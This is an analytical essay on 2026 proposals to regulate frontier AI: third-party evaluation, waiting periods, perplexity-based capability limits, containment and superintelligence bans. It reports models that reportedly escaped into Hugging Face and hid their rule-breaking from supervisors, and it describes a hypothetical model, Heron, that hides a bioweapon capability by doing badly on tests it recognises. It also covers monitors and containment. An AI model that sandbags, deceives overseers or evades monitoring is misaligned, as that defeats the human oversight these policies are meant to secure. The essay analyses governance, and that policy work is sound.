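In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June 2026 that disclosure was no longer enough. He had favoured it earlier because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws convinced him that the risks had arrived.

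He compares frontier models to cars, drugs and aircraft, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if they are badly designed. He wants an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government licenses and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

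The comparison with aircraft makes AI testing sound more mature than it is. Engineers know how much load a wing has to bear, but Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, which correspond closely to two of Amodei's four risks. Amodei himself writes that the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

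The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, describes the scheme in detail. The scheme would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would publish a safety framework and certify every year that it had complied. At least every six months, it would also publish a risk report covering its public models and any substantially riskier ones it used internally. Whenever it released a markedly more capable model or one with much weaker safeguards, it would publish a system card, a document on the model's abilities and test results. It would have 15 days to tell the government about a critical safety incident, such as a theft of weights or a model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring.

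Six months is a long time between reports at the current pace of progress. Anthropic's capability curve suggests that a developer could train three strong systems in that time. Anthropic acknowledges that reports may have to come more often if progress accelerates.

Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and get reasonable answers to its questions. It would then state in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of each risk and whether the redactions were appropriate. It would have to keep trade secrets but could otherwise criticise the developer freely.

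Anthropic is less definite about who could stop a model. It offers lawmakers a set of options and suggests that they might begin with a lighter version. In the main one, a government agency could act on any of four failures:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
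- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the failure, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for these remedies and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Two days after Anthropic published this proposal, the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 without any such process, which is a good argument for limits on official power. But an agency that can't act on its own judgement can be no more reliable than the evaluators whose reports it reads.

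### What the November outline adds

The June framework deals mostly with models that a company releases, but a company could do much of its most dangerous work with models it never releases. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would reach further inside companies. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators, who now need each company's consent. Two further principles concern waiting periods and the pace of development. Under the second, the government could block a training run or a release if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

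Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum, so that states can go further. He also thinks a company that follows the rules should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Lawsuits are already part of outside oversight. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

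Congress may not pass such a law soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to proceed. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats.

### One model's path through the scheme

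Imagine that an American company that signed the accord trains a model called Heron. Heron can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows this, because the model has learned to do badly on tests it recognises.

| Stage | Who could stop Heron in December 2026 | Who else could under the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Managers or the board | The government, under the November outline, if Heron passes a set limit without matching safeguards |
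| Use inside the company | Managers or the board | The government, on the same condition |
| Release | Managers or the board | The agency or a court, under the June framework, after one of the four failures; the government, under the November outline |
| After release | The company, if it kept the weights private; the European Commission, within the EU; perhaps the US Commerce Department, through export law | The agency or a court, in extreme cases |

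During training, an embedded evaluator notices that Heron's biology scores drop whenever a question looks like a test. The evaluator can tell the safety team, the board committee and eventually the public, but the managers can still continue training. Under the November outline, the government could halt the run if Heron had passed the limit for biology. Heron's low scores make it appear to be below that limit, so to stop the run, officials would have to treat the pattern itself as grounds.

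A licensed tester examines Heron before release. If the tester finds the hidden ability, the government can keep the model off the market. If not, an agency under the strictest version of the June limits has no basis for acting, even if its own biologists are worried.

Two months later, a customer gets Heron to write out a working method. If the company sells access over the internet, it can switch Heron off that afternoon. If it has published the weights, a court order won't get them back, and the company may never have heard about the customer.

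Under OpenAI's blueprint, Heron could reach the public before the government had finished testing it. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan calls this the central weakness of the plan, because the check would be weakest when the agency was busiest. She suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a limited extension instead, or that Congress should match CAISI's budget to its workload. Like OpenAI's version, an extension with a fixed end would keep an underfunded office from holding up a harmless product indefinitely.

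### Evaluators who depend on the companies

Evaluators depend on the companies they inspect for access, and may also want money or jobs from them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. OpenAI often also approves individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Before hiring Goodfire as an assessor, OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire rejected the idea.

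Pay is a less obvious problem. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who works beside the company's staff and does the same work for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from the company's investors. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from Enron.

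Anthropic's framework proposes partial remedies. Evaluators would disclose their funding, shareholdings and past employment, and might have to wait before joining a company they had inspected. A common industry fund could pay them. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, to stop companies from shopping around for the most lenient. Random assignment, which METR's arrangement at Anthropic does not include, seems the most valuable of these because an evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing a particular client.

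Khan suggests that it would be simpler for the government to inspect frontier developers itself than to build a private industry to do it, because the United States has only about five of them. Government inspectors wouldn't depend on a developer's fees, and they could use classified information about weapons. But the government would have to recruit inspectors for less than developers pay, and it would need rules on conflicts of interest because those inspectors would have experience at the same developers.

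### Whether this is still self-policing

Karpf's broader complaint is that the arrangement leaves the industry in charge of itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf answers that supervisors sit inside banks because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. The terms Anthropic announced a month later gave METR real freedom to publish, but the company could still end the arrangement.

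Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, so he wants a law. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of his proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Bullock notes that the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make the stronger law one of his priorities. Bullock proposes a fair test, which is for someone to write the bill that the essay describes and see whether Anthropic backs it.

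### Whether the largest companies would benefit

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks had used the phrase to dismiss Amodei's November plan. Karpf, who wants more regulation than Sacks does, also thinks Anthropic's proposals would help the company by forcing competitors to adopt practices it already has.

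The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic can afford evaluators, lawyers and six-monthly reports, and a start-up may not be able to. Khan describes compulsory audits and evaluations as a tollbooth for small companies trying to reach the frontier. Officials also need large companies' help to design the tests, so those companies can influence what counts as dangerous. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with a federal testing framework that they weren't allowed to read.

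Anthropic answers this by exempting small companies through the revenue and spending thresholds. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would have no obligations, however much compute it used. The exemption weakens Sacks's objection, but it also means a careless small company could build a dangerous model without any of these checks. Anthropic says that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. Such a threshold would close this gap, but it would also subject some small companies to the requirements.

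Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry about a different kind of capture. According to Common Dreams, they argue that regulators can't safely judge models case by case, because scientists don't know how to tell how dangerous a model might become. Companies might then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". How serious this is depends on what the regulator does when tests are inconclusive. Under the fourth failure in Anthropic's framework, somebody has to find a significant risk before the agency can act, so a developer could release a model after inconclusive tests. A law could instead require the developer to show that its model is safe, as drug companies must for a new medicine. If nobody yet knew how to show that for superintelligence, the regulator would have to refuse every application to build it.

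## Slowing development and setting limits on capability

Even a regulator that can't tell how dangerous a model will be could limit how quickly models improve, or forbid anyone to train one above a certain level. Some people think these limits matter more than any inspection. They consider development controlled when capability grows no faster than people's ability to check and correct AI systems, and beneficial because people still get the medicines and economic growth it brings, though later than they otherwise would.

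Proposals differ on what to limit. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow capability growth, and in November Amodei proposed a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. OpenAI wants capability ceilings that rise only when developers can show adequate safeguards. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, set out Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, emphasized restricting what an AI system can do by itself in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025).

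| Proposal | Limit | Measure | When it lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A new frontier model may not help build later ones | Days, once a model advances the frontier | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends the wait |
| OpenAI's thresholds | No developer goes past an agreed level of capability | Perplexity, alongside other tests | When developers can show that they are able to monitor such models |
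| Plan A | A ceiling that the United States and China raise together | Monitoring of the data centres that hold nearly all AI chips | When researchers are confident of alignment, around 2040 in the story |
| Suleyman's containment | Restrictions on autonomy and tools | Independent checks, and thresholds for training compute | Never entirely |

### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Amodei says he changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the break-in at Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. He wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits first, and governments to then seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states.

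Amodei still thinks the pause that campaigners requested in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, longer testing, more reliable day-to-day safety work, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

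This argument works well for laboratory research but less well for government. Legislators and inspectors did not need capable models to start work in 2023, and the United States still has no regulator responsible for blocking dangerous releases. The argument also implies that the best time to slow down is just before models become dangerous, because researchers learn most from models near that point, but nobody knows when models will reach it.

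Three months before the essay, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and show that they had slowed. Scientific American quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the call was genuine and expected Amodei to continue development at full speed.

### A waiting period before a new model helps build the next

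Amodei thinks no company should attempt full recursive self-improvement. In November he proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

Without such a rule, a model can start designing its successor the day after it finishes training. The rule gives staff two or three months to study the new model first, while capability researchers use older ones. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

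Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. It has also put off pre-training its next model from November to January, and will delay further if Amodei is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. The company says no incident prompted this. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic gave up time and staff to do this, so Giansiracusa's suspicion looks less fair than it did in June. But Anthropic chose the length of both delays and can change them. thezvi also notes that Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

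The length of the wait matters a lot. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models: one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Under a 90-day rule, Anthropic could not have used the July model for capability research until October, when both of its successors were finished or nearly so. Under the 14-day rule, it could have started using the model by mid-August.

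### How much capability 60 to 90 days represents

METR's time horizons can be used to roughly estimate the wait. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, tests which ones a model can complete, and fits a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

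In November 2026 METR estimated that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t* / 3.6)

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days (2^(2/3.6)) and about 1.8 in 90 days (2^(3/3.6)). A developer whose best model could handle 20-hour tasks would expect to reach 30 to 36 hours in that time. Anthropic's own 14 days correspond to growth of about 9%. At the slower pace that METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025, a doubling about every seven months, task length would have grown by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3 in 60 to 90 days.

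These factors show how far the frontier would move during the wait if nothing slowed it. The wait would hold back less progress than that, because people and older models would carry on with capability research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. On the simplest reading, removing all AI help would slow progress from about 2 times the old rate to 1.2 times. The waiting period would have a smaller effect because it temporarily removes only the newest model's help.

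The formula also assumes a steady doubling time. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck to stop progress from accelerating further. If the doubling time fell to two months, growth over 90 days would be 2.8 times, and a law that fixed the wait in days would allow more growth per wait without anyone having voted to loosen the limit.

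The length of the tasks a model can complete is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score every METR task, that no task requires the model to deal with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. A model with a horizon 1.8 times as long might be no more dangerous, or it might have just become able to get past its monitors, so danger doesn't grow in proportion to the horizon.

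It would make more sense to base the waiting period on how long evaluators need, which is a reason to let an agency extend it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to giving officials that power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. Lawmakers could partly address this objection by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for an extension and letting companies appeal.

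### OpenAI's two principles

A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, however capable it is. OpenAI would instead tie limits to capability. Its first principle is that there should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though these limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Its second is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

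OpenAI thinks the test for the first threshold should be monitorability, meaning whether people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which they read with automated monitors. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects the main ways of auditing models to work less well as models become more capable. He suggests that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to these monitors, and then agree on the next limit.

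OpenAI alone bore the competitive disadvantage of its September 2026 pause, which helps explain why it wants rivals to accept the same rule. A shared threshold would require every company that reached it to stop.

So far the proposal is mostly an outline. Pachocki set no figure or date for the first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. Those gaps matter because a company impatient to continue would have a strong incentive to judge its own monitors good enough.

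### How perplexity works

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity. To predict text, a model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that came next in a passage. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, a kind of average. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, 4. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

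According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a model with a perplexity of 4 scores 1.39 and one with a perplexity of 2 scores 0.69. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, a perplexity of 2.7, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is about 2.

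He uses this measure partly because models outgrow ordinary benchmarks within a few years, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. Perplexity also registers progress whether people or AI systems make the discoveries, which matters because he thinks AI could produce a burst of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. If a company finds a more efficient method and builds a stronger model with the same compute, a threshold for training compute would miss the gain, but perplexity would show it.

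However, developers cannot tell from a score what a model can do. Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear near 0.70. Developers who set a limit there would not know which abilities they were preventing. That may be a good reason to stop, but it makes it hard to argue that 0.70 is safer than 0.72.

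### What perplexity may miss

Perplexity mainly measures the result of pre-training, and much of what makes a model useful or dangerous comes later. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of OpenAI's progress between the two models.

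The score would also be the same whether a model worked alone without tools or with internet access and hundreds of copies of itself. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman* reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Testing how well one of them predicted text would not have shown what they could do together.

Comparing companies is also difficult, partly because their models split text into tokens differently. If one model treats "unhappiness" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, its log-perplexity on that word is 2.08. If another splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, it has predicted the whole word equally well, but its log-perplexity is 0.69 per token. Suleyman suggests dividing by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens, which would fix this. Companies also train on different mixtures of data, as Hindustan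 Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes, and Suleyman's change would not correct for that. OpenAI tests its models on its own computer code, so a model trained mostly on novels would look worse than it is.

Equal steps on the scale also don't mean equal gains in intelligence. Some text is impossible to predict, so no model can reach zero, but nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

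A binding limit might make these faults worse. A company could stop pre-training just short of the limit and put all its effort into reasoning, tools and teams of agents. Pachocki proposes using perplexity with "other measurements", and a workable limit would probably depend on those at least as much as on perplexity.

### Holding AI at human level until 2040

The AI Futures Project wants a delay of years rather than months. Kokotajlo and five co-authors wrote Plan A as a story about what they recommend because they think many policies sound sensible until someone tries to describe them succeeding. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

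In one scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They send all new AI chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect, and move existing chips there too. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still train and sell models, but no model may exceed a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time. All research is public. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights".

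In the scenario, the two governments stop raising the limit on AI capability in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant people. They choose this level because such AIs could do a great deal of alignment research but would still be weak enough to confine. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a true superintelligence.

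The limit ends when researchers are very sure that the AIs are aligned, which happens around 2040 in the story. People then give the AIs the final say over decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon after, though Alexander says people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure. This is an odd ending for a plan to keep AI under control, because people keep power over the AIs for a decade and then give them the most important part of it. OpenAI's principle that people should remain in control of the future seems to rule out such a handover.

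The authors don't want to wait much longer than that, mainly because they expect the agreement to fail eventually. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. They estimate that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until someone could train a dangerous model on a university's computers. Public research would also help a hidden project, so the estimate of a decade depends on good ideas being of little use without many chips.

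Slowing AI development could still allow rapid economic and scientific progress. Alexander imagines economic growth of more than 100% in some years and a cure for cancer by 2035. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." The political conditions for a slowdown are much less plausible. Axios mentions a gridlocked Congress and tension with China, and Kokotajlo answers that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen.

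### Suleyman's case for containment first

Suleyman distinguishes containment (securing and controlling an AI system) from alignment (making it care enough about humans not to harm them). According to *Microsoft AI CEO*, he argued in January 2026 that developers should have robust containment before they pursue alignment. If a developer is wrong about a model's values, restrictions on what the model can access may still prevent a disaster.

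Containment means deciding how much a system may do without asking and which tools it may use, and keeping it inside its intended environment. A contained hospital system might read scans and suggest a diagnosis, but have no way to order drugs or start copies of itself. TecnoAndroid reports that Microsoft's new code of conduct also requires messages between models to stay readable to people, and sets thresholds based on training compute. An efficient developer can stay below compute thresholds, a weakness already seen in California's law.

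Suleyman also prefers systems that specialise in one field. Microsoft's medical system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of a set of very hard diagnostic cases, against about 20% for doctors. But it works by directing general-purpose AI models, so its success doesn't show that developers can do without them. His list of promising uses also includes a companion that helps people with learning and everyday life, which is a very broad role.

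Microsoft's AI chief puts containment first, and this affects which values he wants a model to have. In Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (2026), he objects to Anthropic training Claude on the idea that it might be conscious and deserve welfare. He thinks this could make it "a lot harder to turn it off or to control it", though he accepts that researchers would need to test this by experiment.

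Suleyman expects people to have to contain and align such systems in perpetuity, so he proposes no end to the limits. They will be expensive, because customers pay for agents that work unsupervised, and a company that restricts its agents may lose business to one that doesn't. He calls this a collective action problem and, like Amodei, is open to slowing development when safety can't keep up.

### Whether rivals and governments would slow down

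The obvious objection to all these proposals is that if one developer slows down, others will carry on. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Other company heads supported his September call, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that some of them promised little. Altman said he agreed on the need for pacing and Musk's whole response was "Dario is right," but neither backed a particular limit on speed.

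Amodei proposes a law that binds every American developer. To keep China from overtaking the United States, he also wants tighter chip controls and stronger protection against theft and distillation. thezvi, who is usually more critical of Anthropic, agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks that lead is larger than Amodei does.

Alberto reports that Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. China has some grounds for the complaint, since Amodei would ask it to cooperate on safety while denying it the best chips. Alexander thinks China would accept Plan A because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it. By the same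 reasoning, the US has a motive to refuse because it is ahead.

The two governments have since moved a little closer. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it wouldn't commit either country to slowing development.

### Progress that builds up behind a limit

During a pause in training, chip makers would keep improving their products and researchers would keep having ideas. When the pause ended, developers could use all these advances at once. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a year of accumulated progress would increase the length of tasks AI can complete about tenfold in one jump, which might be more dangerous than the same growth spread over twelve months.

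That figure is an upper bound, because researchers learn much of what they know by training models, and a ceiling would stop them from training the largest ones. The size of the jump also depends on how the limit is lifted. Plan A would raise the ceiling in steps, and OpenAI's successive thresholds could work the same way. Amodei's waiting period would lead to a smaller jump because capability research never stops, although a company could prepare a long list of experiments and start them all as soon as the wait ended.

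### Agreements between competitors

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, whatever the companies' motives. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

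Congress could remove most of the antitrust difficulty by imposing the limit itself, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It could also exempt narrow safety agreements from antitrust law. But laws take time, so Amodei wants companies to begin by setting voluntary standards together. Agreeing on common tests is probably less legally risky than agreeing not to release models before a certain date.

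### Whether anyone would use the time well

Anthropic's delay suggests how companies might spend extra time. Fixing 18,000 security problems makes models harder to steal, but it doesn't show whether a model has the right goals. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, though probably not fast enough to keep up if pre-training accelerates.

Some evidence suggests that developers could do better if they used their newest models for safety research. Noahpinion describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. If those results carry over to other problems, the exemption for safety work could be the most valuable feature of the waiting period. Companies would need to apply the exemption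 strictly, because safety research sometimes improves capability as well.

thezvi doubts that Amodei's approach is enough even if companies use the time sensibly. He thinks it assumes that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this. Anthropic justifies building frontier models partly by saying that its good practices spread to competitors, but by staying near the front it also gives them a reason to go faster. Amodei promises to stop if he ever concludes that AI can't be built safely. thezvi asks how he would find out.

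Thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. That reason would not apply if everyone paused, but Amodei also argues that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, so thezvi presumes he would still say no.

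## Banning superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Campaigners for a ban want an indefinite pause of the kind Amodei would probably reject, but they would limit it to superintelligence and the work that leads to it. They don't think anyone is developing superintelligence in a controlled way today, including the companies that have slowed down.

### Why the builders should have to prove safety

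The events of 2026, which involved models far short of superintelligence, give the campaigners evidence on all three senses of control. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI could not control its own models, which got into Hugging Face and four other public services. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the models acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and tried to hide it. Nobody controlled the research as a whole, and outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its restricted launch.

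The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published the general argument for a ban together with a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that nobody can predict with any certainty how a trained model will act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers haven't solved even the easier problems of this kind, since users can still talk models into breaking their rules and models still lie to users. The harder problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. If a superintelligence took power, developers could not use that failure to improve the next design, as aircraft engineers do after a crash.

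Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Asked to suppose that AI could outperform humans at every task, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Governments demand strict precautions from the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. On this argument, the burden of proof should fall on a company that wants to build superintelligence to show that it is safe, rather than on critics.

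These percentages are opinions, and most of the researchers surveyed gave a lower one. Nobody has data on superintelligence comparable to the pump and valve failure rates that reactor designers can use to estimate the chance of an accident. But a developer who can't estimate a risk hasn't shown that it is small, so the uncertainty seems to support putting the burden of proof on the developer, though a sceptic could say that governments shouldn't ban a technology based on guesses.

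It is harder to say how far below superintelligence the burden of proof should begin. Scher and colleagues want it to begin well below that level, because developers can't predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They also want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to police how people use it as well as who trains the next one.

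### From a public statement to a treaty

The open letter of 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 instead called for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and public support for developing it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, but it didn't specify how a government would enforce the prohibition.

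Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 lawmakers in both the United States and the United Kingdom had proposed bills to ban superintelligence. The MP Alex Sobel proposed the British bill, with support from the nonprofit ControlAI. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, has argued for an international treaty since 2023, when he and Akash Wasil drafted one based on a worldwide cap on the compute used to train a model.

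The case for a treaty is that a ban in one country would delay superintelligence only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Aguirre's proposal to build tools instead

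The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, has tried to define which systems should be off limits. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how wide a range of tasks they can handle) and intelligence (how well they perform those tasks). A chess program is highly intelligent in one narrow field. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits is general but not very autonomous.

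Aguirre opposes building any system that combines all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people, because it could replace people outright. Developers would instead build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three, and people would supervise it. He expects such tools to transform medicine and science. He thinks a system with all three would be dangerous even if its makers solved alignment, because a few companies could absorb much of the economy and rival states might go to war over it.

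He proposes four measures:

- Developers would account for the compute they use to train and run models.
- Governments would set hard caps on both. A cap on running a model limits how fast it can think and act.
- Anyone who built a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for the harm it did even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited systems would get legal protection.
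- Safety requirements would rise with risk, and the most dangerous systems would need guarantees before development as well as before release.

Aguirre's plan is weakest on autonomy, because autonomy is easy to add. A developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by letting it run programs and feeding the results back to it. Autonomy lagged behind the other two properties when Aguirre wrote in March 2025, but companies now sell general models that work alone on software tasks for the equivalent of a person's working day or longer. Many of today's products are close to the combination he wants to prevent, so his plan would have to reverse some of what companies have done since.

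### MIRI's draft agreement

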